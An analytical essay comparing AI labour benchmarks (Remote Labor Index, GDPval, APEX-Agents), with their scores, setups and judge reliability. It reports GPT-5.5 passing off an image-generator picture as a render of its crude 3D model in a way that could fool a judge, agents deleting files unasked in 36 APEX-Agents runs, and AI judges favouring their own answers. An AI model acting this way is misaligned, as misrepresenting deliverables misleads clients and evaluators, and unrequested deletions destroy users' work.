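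### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, an AI agent sold as a finished product, led the first results by completing six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. The projects Manus completed tended to be cheaper ones, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that freelancers had earned for all 240.

Many of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent supplied eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The agents did better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

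In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* with 4.17%, or ten projects. The next large change came in July, when Scale Labs' RLI leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported a slightly higher score for Fable 5, 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, that score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of every other model.

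The testing conditions also improved a lot between February and July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new setup in which agents had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The leaderboard originally limited spending to $30 per project. The new limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

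The leaderboard includes no older models run in the new setup, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the setup and how much from the models. Better models clearly account for some of the rise, since Fable 5 completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5 under broadly similar conditions. But Fable 5's larger budget may also have helped, because many of its projects would have hit the $50 limit.

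The developers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. They set its strictness so that its acceptance rate for four earlier models about matched the human rate of roughly 3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

A bathroom redesign shows how a judge could be fooled. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The actual model was crude and had no surface detail. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but current agents are bad at using 3D software, whether they are doing the work or judging it.

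### Why the two scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 public | 240, of which 10 public |
| Origin | Written by experts from their own work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Which deliverable is the human's | Hidden from graders | Known to evaluators |
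| Time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Latest top score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the gap doesn't come from testing different models. It doesn't come from having to search for information either, because both benchmarks supply the material the worker needs, apart from what is on the web. A test can therefore be very hard for AI even when the material is supplied. In February 2026, the top score on APEX-Agents, where the agent does have to search, was 30%, well above scores on the Remote Labor Index.

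The July results suggest that project length is not the main reason for the gap between the two benchmarks, though the evidence is still thin. Brand and Burnham gave length as one of their reasons in February. The freelance projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, and GDPval win rates fall on longer tasks. But the two benchmarks overlap in length, as a quarter of the public GDPval tasks take ten hours or more and half of the freelance projects take less than 11.5. If length were the main problem, models should do far better on the shorter freelance projects. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, success rates were flat or slightly higher on the longer ones, although there were few successes to divide into groups.

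The kind of output is a better explanation. Brand and Burnham note that models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The Remote Labor Index results fit this pattern. Agents did well when they could write text or code, or make a single picture, and badly when they had to keep a 3D design consistent or check that an animation matched its soundtrack. The Center gives transcribing music as an example of a task that is quick for a skilled person but still beyond the models. GDPval's occupations include film editors and audio technicians, but most of its tasks involve research and writing.

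Unsuitable software made the freelance projects even harder. The test computers run Linux, which doesn't support common professional programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so agents had to use free alternatives. Agents working from the command line made videos with a separate Google model, which often got the text in them wrong. At first, these agents also had just one hour per project and little useful software installed.

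But fixing some of these problems has closed only a small part of the gap. The developers extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 3.75%. The July setup was better, but GPT-5.5 reached only 6.3% with it. The agents still lacked some of the programs that professionals use, which may lower their scores somewhat but is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 80 points.

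Some of the gap may come from the judging. A freelance project often requires several connected files, and a single missing or broken file can make the whole project fail. The evaluators also know which deliverable is the professional's, which could make them judge the AI's more harshly. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked the accepted AI deliverables to remove mistaken passes, but don't describe a similar check for mistaken rejections. These choices probably lower the scores a little. They can't account for most of the failures at launch, when agents were submitting corrupted files and videos only a few seconds long.

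### What a comparison with one human deliverable can show

Comparing whole deliverables catches problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a report that is correct but unpleasant to read. It also makes the score meaningful to a client. But both benchmarks compare AI work with only one person's work on each task, so they don't show how often a second competent professional would win the same comparison.

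The missing human score matters because the first professional has an advantage. In GDPval, the person who wrote the task also produced the human deliverable, so they knew exactly what the request meant. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did the original job supplied the brief. Another good lawyer or designer might lose to the first professional fairly often, so 100% is not a realistic human score on either test.

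Patwardhan and colleagues treat a GDPval score of 50% as parity with the experts, but this is too low when ties count as successes. If two equally good professionals tied on 14% of tasks, as GPT-5.2 Pro did with the experts, each would win 43% and so win or tie 57%. If they tied on 21%, each would win or tie about 60%. GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly past parity, since it won 60% of its comparisons and lost 26%. But a model that won or tied 52% of its comparisons would probably still lose more often than it won.

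Disagreement between graders also pulls scores towards the middle. If graders sometimes prefer the worse deliverable, a model whose work was always better than the expert's would still lose some comparisons. Nobody knows the highest GDPval score a model could achieve, and 84.9% may be closer to it than it looks.

The scores are harder to interpret because formatting influenced the graders. GPT-5 followed instructions better than Claude Opus 4.1 and made few errors of fact or calculation, yet Claude came first, partly because its documents and slides looked better. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its layouts, among other things, its win rate rose by five percentage points. It is reasonable to give formatting some weight, because a client would send back a PDF full of black squares. But a wrong figure in a well-formatted spreadsheet could do far more damage, and a grader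 may not notice it.

Brand and Burnham also question whether graders in both benchmarks judged the work as a paying customer would, rather than by appearance. They found little information on how the organisers encouraged this, beyond the Remote Labor Index's instruction to imagine a reasonable client. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators averaged 11 minutes, which is enough to notice a truncated video but not much time to check the dimensions on a floor plan.

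## Tests in a simulated workplace: APEX-Agents in January 2026

Before any tasks were written, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 professionals from Mercor's network about how they spend their working time. The respondents were 92 lawyers, 77 management consultants and 58 financial and investment analysts, with an average of 10.8 years' experience. They spent 47% of their time on the core work of the job, and most of the rest on meetings, messages, administration and learning. The largest core activity was financial modelling for the analysts (23.5% of core time), data analysis for the consultants (17.8%) and research for the lawyers (24.9%).

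The experts who wrote the tasks saw these results, but the tasks only partly match them. Legal research makes up 47 of the 160 law tasks, close to its share of lawyers' core time. Consultants spend 15.1% of their core time preparing and giving presentations, and analysts 11.9%, yet only six of the 480 tasks ask for a presentation. Consultants and lawyers each spend about a tenth of their core time in contact with customers, which doesn't fit a test where the agent can't ask anyone a question.

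### Building a world

A world is the set of files and messages that one project leaves behind. To make one, Mercor gave a team of experts roles such as partner, associate or analyst, while another expert played the customer. Over five to ten days, the team carried out the project in Google Workspace. They planned the work, did research, emailed each other, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides good enough to send to a customer.

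*Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) lists what accumulates during a project, including meeting notes, interim versions, chat exchanges and calendar invitations. The experts had to keep their conversations with Mercor out of the simulated world, so that it held only what colleagues on the project would have written. According to Foody and colleagues, the cloud storage company Box helped Mercor work out what a real company's file system looks like, and Harvey commented on the law worlds.

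In one consulting world, a team from NorthPoint Strategy Partners is preparing a five-year international expansion plan for PureLife Wellness. The team has to map global demand, study consumer trends, compare ways of entering each market, and decide which countries and products to prioritize. An agent given a task in this world has not seen any of that work, so it has to work out from the files what the team did and where the results are.

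APEX-Agents has 33 worlds: ten in banking, eleven in consulting and twelve in law. They average 166 files each. Twenty-two have only fictional companies, nine put real companies in fictional situations, and two have both real and fictional companies. Fictional companies make the test cleaner because a model can't have learned their figures in training.

### From world to task

Once a world was complete, experts wrote 8 to 20 tasks that an agent could do only by using that world's files. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require a written reply. The other 58 require the agent to create or edit a file, usually a spreadsheet or a document.

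Vidgen and colleagues publish one task in full, which they chose because it is short. It asks for the price-earnings ratio of KVUE, the stock-market ticker of the consumer health company Kenvue. This ratio is the price of a share divided by the company's yearly earnings per share. The request specifies the price implied by the team's discounted cash flow (DCF) model, which values a company by the cash it should generate in future. The earnings have to be the diluted figure in the annual financials dated 23 December 2025. An agent would go through roughly these steps:

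1. Look up which tools exist, and pick the ones for listing files and reading spreadsheets.
2. List the files and find the DCF model.
3. List the model's tabs, open the right one, and find the implied share price, which may differ from the market price.
4. Find the annual financials with the right date.
5. Read off the diluted earnings per share. This figure counts shares that the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options, so it is usually a little lower than the basic figure.
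6. Divide the price by the earnings and round to two decimal places.
7. Submit the answer.

Suppose the model implies a price of $24.00 and diluted earnings are $0.75 a share, so the answer is 32.00. An agent that used basic earnings of $0.76 would get 31.58 and fail, even though it had found both files and divided correctly. If the financials cover several years, the agent also has to choose the year, because the request doesn't specify one. But the request does name both sources, so the agent has to find them but doesn't have to decide what counts as good evidence.

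Each task has a rubric of 1 to 10 criteria. The experts included only what an answer must contain to complete the task, which is why Mercor uses Pass@1 as the main score. Banking tasks average 2.93 criteria, compared with 4.57 in law and 4.68 in consulting, because more of them ask for a single number. The experts also wrote a model answer for every task and graded it by hand to check that the rubric matched the request. Anyone can download the dataset after sharing contact details and accepting terms that forbid training on it.

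### The check by other experts

Mercor had experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks do 96 of the 480 from scratch, to check whether someone else could complete them, whether the rubrics were fair, and how long the work took. Vidgen and colleagues found a minor problem with the request, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10% of these tasks. They fixed the problems and "cascaded" the fixes to the rest of the dataset. This could correct a recurring mistake, such as unclear wording about rounding, but not a wrong figure in a single rubric, which someone has to find by checking that task. Some of the other 384 tasks probably still had such errors.

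The 96 tasks also took less time than experts had estimated, averaging 1.37 hours instead of 1.70. The estimates were 0.33 hours, or 24%, too high. Vidgen and colleagues give the overestimate as 0.45 hours, or 33%, but they seem to have subtracted the measured time from 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks. If the other estimates are too high by the same proportion, the average APEX-Agents task takes a professional about an hour and a half.

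Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many of the 96 tasks the experts would have passed under the rubric. The check is evidence that people can do the tasks, but it doesn't provide a human score to compare with the agents' 24.0%.

### Tasks revised to be hard for agents

While writing tasks, the experts could run them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise them based on the results. Vidgen and colleagues call this iterating "adversarially". It is a sensible way to keep the benchmark from being too easy, but it makes the scores harder to interpret.

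The 24.0% score can't be used to estimate how much professional work agents could do in January 2026. Foody and colleagues say Mercor's approach helped it identify cases where current models were unreliable. A random sample of the same professionals' tasks would probably have included more easy ones and produced higher scores.

Research on older benchmarks suggests how strong this effect can be. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four language tests and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 different models. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. When the strongest model was used to filter the questions, no model scored above 45%, not far from what guessing would give.

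The filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. Similarly, an expert who revises a task until agents fail it could end up with an unclear task instead of a difficult one, since agents fail both. Mercor's reviewers will have caught some unclear tasks, but the minor problems in 10% of the checked tasks show that they missed others.

Revision can also distort the ranking, because it targets particular models. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured this on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by keeping only the tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models had solved. With eight models on the panel, a member scored about 4 points lower on the remaining tasks than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. The penalty was 8 or 9 points with four members and 0.4 with 96. Li then scored the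 panel's members on answers to a different version of the prompts, which were not used in the filtering. About a third of the penalty remained.

The APEX-Agents results fit this pattern. The three models that the experts used, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all scored between 18.3% and 18.4%, while the two leaders, Gemini 3 Flash with 24.0% and GPT-5.2 with 23.0%, were outside that pool. Li's figures suggest that a disadvantage of a few points is plausible for a pool of three, so part of the five-point gap may come from the way the experts wrote the tasks. It is hard to say how much, because Mercor's experts rewrote tasks and could choose which of the three agents to try, whereas Li filtered a fixed set. GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5 and might have beaten it on any set of tasks. Being outside the pool did not guarantee a good score, since Grok 4 reached only 15.2%.

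### The agent's tools

An agent in an ordinary world has nine applications: mail, chat, a calendar, documents, spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs, a file system and code execution. Together they contain 63 tools, each of which performs one action, such as reading a spreadsheet tab. Two of the banking worlds also include company filings and market data, which add another 187 tools.

The agent starts with an almost empty "toolbelt", because descriptions of so many tools would take up a lot of the text that a model can handle at once. It begins with tools for finding, adding and removing other tools, and for keeping a to-do list. To read a PDF, it first has to add the PDF reader. When the harness summarises a long conversation, it leaves the ten most recent messages unchanged. Vidgen and colleagues chose the limit of 250 steps after finding that in longer runs the agent was typically stuck repeating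 itself.

The standing instructions bar the agent from asking questions, require it to use code for calculations, and forbid rounding unless the task calls for it. They also include a warning that the code tool uses a different path to the files from every other tool, a complication unrelated to banking or law.

The eight agents made about 1.27 million tool calls. The most common was code execution, with 256,000 calls, followed by adding a tool to the toolbelt, with 200,000. Inspecting a tool accounted for another 78,000. About 22% of the calls were therefore for managing tools, so the agents' scores partly reflect how well they do this.

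The ten tools that agents used most include none for mail or chat. Nearly all of them list files or read spreadsheets, PDFs and documents. This fits the KVUE example, where everything the agent needs is in two files, better than it fits Mercor's description of work spread across documents and chat threads. However, the tenth tool was called 37,000 times, an average of more than once per run, so agents could have opened the mail in many runs without a mail tool reaching the top ten.

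### The judge

Gemini 3 Flash, on its low reasoning setting, graded the launch results. An auxiliary judge first identified what each criterion applied to, such as the written reply or one edited spreadsheet.

To test the judge, experts graded three agents' answers to 60 of the tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts. This produced 747 verdicts to compare.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
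| Experts: met | 208 | 4 |
| Experts: not met | 7 | 528 |

The judge agreed with the experts in 736 cases, or 98.5%. It wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that agents had met and wrongly accepted 1.3% of those they had not met. Because agents failed most criteria, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts 71.6% of the time.

Small errors on single criteria add up because an answer must meet every criterion to pass. If the errors are independent, the judge would wrongly fail about 7% of perfect answers to a task with four criteria (1 − 0.981⁴). It also passes a few answers that fall short on one criterion, but on balance the launch scores may be a point or two too low. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four wrongful rejections. Vidgen and colleagues advise caution about differences of less than one point.

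The check covers only how well the judge applied the criteria as written. It didn't reveal the scattergunning that Mercor addressed in version 1.1.

Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, was also one of the agents tested, and it scored highest. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that it favoured its own answers. They argue that specific criteria leave less room for favouritism than a vague standard such as "helpfulness", and they say the judge never saw the agent's steps. They also report that, of the 84 criteria on which experts checked Gemini 3 Flash's own answers, the judge wrongly marked only one as met.

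Specific criteria may protect less than they hoped. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as judges on criteria that a computer program can verify, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. Most of the judges were more likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met if the answer was their own. In the worst case, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake for its own code as for code from unrelated models. On a test of following simple instructions, the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two judges. Pombal and colleagues did not test a Gemini model, but the two larger models they tested from Gemma, Google's open family, showed almost no bias on code.

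Mercor's check is too small to rule out a moderate bias, but it makes an extreme one unlikely. Gemini 3 Flash probably failed 50 or 60 of its 84 criteria. If it had wrongly accepted its own failures at 20 times the average rate of 1.3%, the experts would have found about 13 to 16 mistakes, but they found one. At three times the average rate, they would have expected to find about two, so finding one would not be surprising.

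A threefold bias would raise Gemini 3 Flash's score by at most two points, even if every failed run had missed just one criterion. That could have put it ahead of GPT-5.2, which finished one point behind, but it couldn't account for the 5.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5. There is also no obvious bias towards Google's models in general, since Gemini 3 Pro scored the same as Opus 4.5. Bias towards one model also can't explain why all eight failed more than three-quarters of the time.

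### Results for the first eight models

Each model attempted all 480 tasks eight times. Mercor used the high reasoning setting where one was available. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are open models, which anyone can download and run. The last three columns give Pass@1 for each job.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean score | Banking | Consulting | Law |
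|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% | 17.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
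| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

Vidgen and colleagues compared every pair of models with McNemar's test and corrected for the number of comparisons. The test uses the tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails. If two models are equally good, each should succeed on about half of those tasks.

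Twenty of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant, and the models fall into three groups. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than all the others but did not differ significantly from each other. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 form a middle group with no significant differences, even between its highest score (18.4%) and its lowest (15.2%). The two open models scored significantly lower than the rest and about the same as each other.

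On average, the eight models passed 17.8% of the banking tasks, 17.1% of the law tasks and 12.3% of the consulting tasks. But banking was the hardest job for nearly every model on APEX-1. The shorter banking rubrics may explain the good banking results on APEX-Agents. Differences between models within a job are more informative. GPT-5 passed 27.3% of the banking tasks and 15.3% of the law tasks, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did better in law.

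### Eight attempts at the same task

In eight attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once, including 13.4% that it passed every time. It passed the other 23.3% a little under half the time. If it had the same 24% chance of passing each task, it would have passed about 89% of them at least once and almost none all eight times. Most of the variation in its results therefore comes from differences between the tasks.

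Further attempts would have added little, since the eighth raised the share of tasks passed at least once by no more than one percentage point for any model. GPT-5.2 had the highest share, but it failed 60% of the tasks on all eight attempts. Some of those tasks may have been too hard for it, and others may have had faulty rubrics that no correct answer could satisfy.

The models seem to differ more in consistency than Vidgen and colleagues conclude. The researchers infer that the difference is small because the models' order stays the same as the number of required passes goes up. But while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same Pass@1, Gemini 3 Pro passed more of the tasks at least once (37.3%, compared with 31.0% for GPT-5) and fewer of them every time (6.5%, compared with 7.7%).

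Repeated attempts also allow a comparison of successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. In 937 of the 3,840 model-task pairs, the model passed at least once and failed at least once. The successful runs took about six fewer steps and made nearly six fewer tool calls, though they used a slightly wider range of tools. They were also three percentage points more likely to use code. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that successful agents avoid repeatedly calling the same unproductive tools. The extra steps could also be a result of the failure, if an agent that has missed the right file keeps looking for it. In that case, a lower step limit wouldn't help.

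### How runs failed

The table shows how much each model did per run and what happened in the runs that didn't pass. The token counts include everything the model read as well as what it wrote.

| Model | Steps | Tokens per run | Ran out of steps | Met no criteria | Met some criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 5,315,000 | 3.2% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 1,042,000 | 2.7% | 40.8% | 33.5% |
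| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 467,000 | 0.2% | 46.4% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 667,000 | 0.1% | 46.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | 34 | 1,011,000 | 1.1% | 46.9% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4 | 31 | 632,000 | 0.0% | 50.5% | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 1,635,000 | 6.5% | 62.2% | 26.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92 | 1,620,000 | 29.8% | 47.1% | 19.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash led the benchmark while using about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 and eight times as many as Gemini 3 Pro. Almost all of the difference was input. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 49,000 tokens per run, almost the same as GPT-5. The harness resends the conversation to the model at every step, so a long document added early is counted again at each later step. Gemini 3 Flash took more steps than GPT-5.2 and received more than three times as much text per step.

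Dividing the tokens by the pass rate gives a rough measure of efficiency. Gemini 3 Flash used about 22 million tokens for every task it passed, GPT-5.2 about 4.5 million and Claude Opus 4.5 about 2.5 million. The order of the models might therefore change under a fixed token budget. These figures don't rank the models by cost, because providers charge different prices per token. Taking more steps was clearly not enough to score well, as Kimi K2 Thinking took the most steps and had the lowest score.

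Running out of steps was a serious problem only for Kimi K2 Thinking, which hit the limit in 29.8% of its runs. The commercial models rarely reached it, so a higher limit could have raised their scores by only a few points.

Each model failed every criterion in at least 40% of its runs. Short rubrics explain some of these failures, because 92 tasks (19% of the total) have only one criterion, so any wrong answer scores zero. But even if Gemini 3 Flash had failed all of those tasks, at least 21% of its runs would still have been complete failures on tasks with two or more criteria. Another third of its runs met some criteria and missed others. A colleague might have been able to use parts of those answers, but only after checking which parts were right.

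Agents did worse when they had to produce a file. The pass rate on these tasks was lower by 4.9 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.2 for GPT-5.2. With only 58 such tasks, a model's score on them has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the evidence that files are harder is weak. The small number of these tasks matters more than the drop, because bankers, consultants and lawyers spend much of their time producing spreadsheets, slides and contracts, and only 12% of the benchmark's tasks require a file.

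Agents deleted files in 36 of the 30,720 runs, although no task asked them to. GPT-5.2 was responsible for 21 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking never deleted anything. At that overall rate, about one run in 850, a firm that ran thousands of such tasks a month would lose files regularly. The deletions may not have affected the scores, because the criteria cover only what an answer must contain.

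Foody and colleagues write that many agents failed because they couldn't handle ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of the whole task, and not because they lacked capability. The launch paper doesn't provide numbers to support this. Vidgen and colleagues counted how runs ended but didn't classify what went wrong, and the judge never saw the steps the agents took. In the KVUE task, an agent that never found the annual financials and one that opened them but read the wrong line would both score zero.

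## How the tests differ, and the same models on both

APEX-Agents differs from APEX-1 and GDPval in many ways besides whether the model has to find its own material. The table draws on papers by Bencheck et al., Patwardhan et al. and Vidgen et al. Its information on irrelevant material comes from Brand and Burnham's February 2026 comparison of GDPval and APEX-Agents.

| | APEX-1 | GDPval | APEX-Agents 1.0 |
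|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 2.7 hours | About 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Who finds the inputs | The task's author | The task's author, apart from web research | The agent |
| Irrelevant material | Little | Little | A lot |
| Output | Text | Mostly files | A message in 422 of 480 tasks, otherwise a file |
| Grading | Judge model with a rubric | Experts compare AI and human deliverables | Judge model with a rubric |
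| Criteria per task | 14.81 | No rubric | 4.06 |
| Main measure | Mean score | Win rate | Pass@1 |
| Access to tasks | All 400 held out, 100 separate ones public | 220 of 1,320 public | All 480 public |

The benchmarks differ in how much a model must search for its inputs. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of the GDPval tasks involve research and rely on live web access, and about a third come with no reference files. APEX-1 also requires some searching, because the relevant figure may be anywhere in the supplied documents, but the model never has to decide which file to open.

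In APEX-Agents, most of the files have nothing to do with the task. Brand and Burnham describe a law task in which the agent must decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The file system holds information about the breach and articles on the GDPR, but also another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. Other worlds contain duplicate files and half-finished projects. Brand and Burnham couldn't say how realistic this mess is.

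### Long for agents, short for people

Vidgen and colleagues call the APEX-Agents tasks "long-horizon", but these tasks take people less time than those in either of the other tests. GDPval's tasks average about 7 hours. A few very long tasks raise that average, but the median public task still takes five hours, and only about a quarter take less than 2.4 hours.

The task times for APEX-1 and APEX-Agents are experts' estimates, so they could be wrong about which benchmark has the longer tasks. Mercor's timed sample suggests that APEX-Agents tasks take about an hour and a half on average, and for the APEX-1 tasks to be that short, their estimates would have to be 80% too high. But the APEX-1 estimates may include time that a professional would spend gathering documents, which the model is given.

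APEX-Agents tasks are "long-horizon" in the sense that the agent takes many steps. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 averaged 27 steps and about 29 tool calls per APEX-Agents task, whereas on APEX-1 they answered in one step. Most of the agents' work is reading. Their runs used between 467,000 and about a million tokens, but their final answers averaged fewer than 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. Patwardhan and colleagues also use the term for GDPval, but they mean the hours a professional needs for a task.

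The time people need for an APEX-Agents task is a poor guide to how hard it is for agents. Law tasks take people longest, at an estimated 2.40 hours, compared with 1.69 for consulting and 1.36 for banking. But the same four models passed 19.0% of the law tasks and 12.5% of the consulting tasks.

### Four models on both Mercor tests

Only these four models appear in both the APEX-Agents launch results and the November 2025 APEX-1 results. Each had eight runs per task on both tests. All four came out before Mercor published the APEX-Agents tasks, so they can't have trained on those tasks.

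Neither paper compares the two sets of results. The averages here and in the rest of this section are new calculations from the papers' tables.

| Model | APEX-1 mean score | APEX-Agents mean score | APEX-Agents Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 32.9% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.3% | 34.1% | 18.4% |
| Grok 4 | 63.5% | 30.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.1% | 34.8% | 18.4% |
| Average | 64.5% | 33.0% | 17.6% |

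The average APEX-1 score is 46.9 points higher than the average Pass@1 on APEX-Agents. The mean score on APEX-Agents splits this gap into two parts:

- Requiring every criterion, instead of giving partial credit, accounts for 33.0 − 17.6 = 15.4 points.
- The other 64.5 − 33.0 = 31.5 points remain when both tests give partial credit.

About a third of the gap therefore comes from a stricter definition of success. The split is similar across models. The stricter definition accounts for 14.6 (GPT-5) to 16.4 (Opus 4.5) points of the gap, and the remainder ranges from 28.3 points (Opus 4.5) to 34.1 (GPT-5).

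APEX-1 also covers medicine, which APEX-Agents doesn't, but excluding the medical tasks would raise the four-model average on APEX-1 only from 64.5% to 64.6%.

The 31-point gap depends on the choice of measure. If both tests used all-or-nothing scoring, the gap between their Pass@1 scores could be far smaller, because perfect answers are probably rare on APEX-1's long rubrics. Partial credit can still be a reasonable basis for the comparison, since an APEX-1 answer can miss a minor criterion and still be useful.

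GDPval can't join this comparison, because it reports win rates and, of these four models, Patwardhan and colleagues tested only GPT-5 and Grok 4.

### What the other 31 points include

The two tests have different tasks, so the remaining 31 points don't measure how much harder a task becomes when the model has to find its material. The jobs also differ slightly, since APEX-1 is based on an investment banking associate's work and APEX-Agents on that of an analyst, who is usually more junior.

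Selection for difficulty probably explains some of the 31 points, because Mercor's experts could test APEX-Agents tasks on three of these four models (all except Grok 4) and then revise the tasks. APEX-1's reviewers also wanted challenging tasks, but Bencheck and colleagues don't describe testing and revising them in this way.

There is little sign that this hurt those three models more than others. With partial credit on both tests, the three averaged 30.9 points lower on APEX-Agents than on APEX-1, while Grok 4 scored 33.2 points lower. But revision could have made the tasks harder for all models, and we couldn't tell from comparing these four.

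Partial credit also doesn't remove the differences between the criteria. Those in APEX-Agents cover only what an answer must contain, while the longer APEX-1 rubrics can also reward easier points. Suppose a legal memo needs four essential findings, and a longer rubric adds eleven simple points, such as naming the relevant statute. A memo with all the simple points and two of the findings would score 13 out of 15, or 87%, on the longer rubric, but 50% on a rubric with only the four findings. This could explain much of the 31 points, but the papers don't show how many of the APEX-1 criteria are easy.

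The judge models are a less likely explanation for the gap. When experts checked the APEX-Agents judge, its wrong passes and wrong rejections almost cancelled out, changing the mean score by only 0.4 points. A lenient judge on APEX-1 could still have widened the gap, but only a very lenient one could explain most of it.

Differences in tools also complicate the comparison. Models can run code only on APEX-Agents, so the 31 points may understate how much searching lowers scores. But Brand and Burnham suspected that the APEX-Agents harness held models back. Many of its tools do little more than wrap standard Python packages, and the models may be better at using those packages directly. Separating these causes takes experiments that keep the tasks the same, as Patwardhan and colleagues did when they removed context from GDPval prompts.

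### Why banking went from last to first

The four models did clearly best in law on APEX-1, but not on APEX-Agents.

| Job | APEX-1 mean score | APEX-Agents Pass@1 | Criteria per APEX-Agents task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 72.7% | 19.0% | 4.57 |
| Consulting | 61.3% | 12.5% | 4.68 |
| Banking | 59.8% | 21.2% | 2.93 |

Banking moves from last place to first, while law stays ahead of consulting on both tests. The short banking rubrics are one possible explanation for banking's move.

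A rough way to test this explanation is to assume that a model meets each criterion independently, and work out what success rate per criterion would produce each Pass@1. For a task with n criteria, this is the nth root of Pass@1:

- Banking: 0.212^(1/2.93) = 59%
- Consulting: 0.125^(1/4.68) = 64%
- Law: 0.190^(1/4.57) = 70%

The adjustment puts the jobs back in their APEX-1 order, but it is much too strong. These rates average 64%, while the models met 33.0% of criteria on average. Criteria on the same task tend to fail together, so rubric length matters less than the calculation implies.

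Scores on both measures for each job are better evidence. Mercor published these in September 2026 for law (*Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*), consulting (*Best AI models for management consulting agents*) and banking (*Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*). The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Job | Pass@1 | Mean score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 71.2% | 85.7% | 14.5 points |
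| Consulting | 80.0% | 84.7% | 4.7 points |
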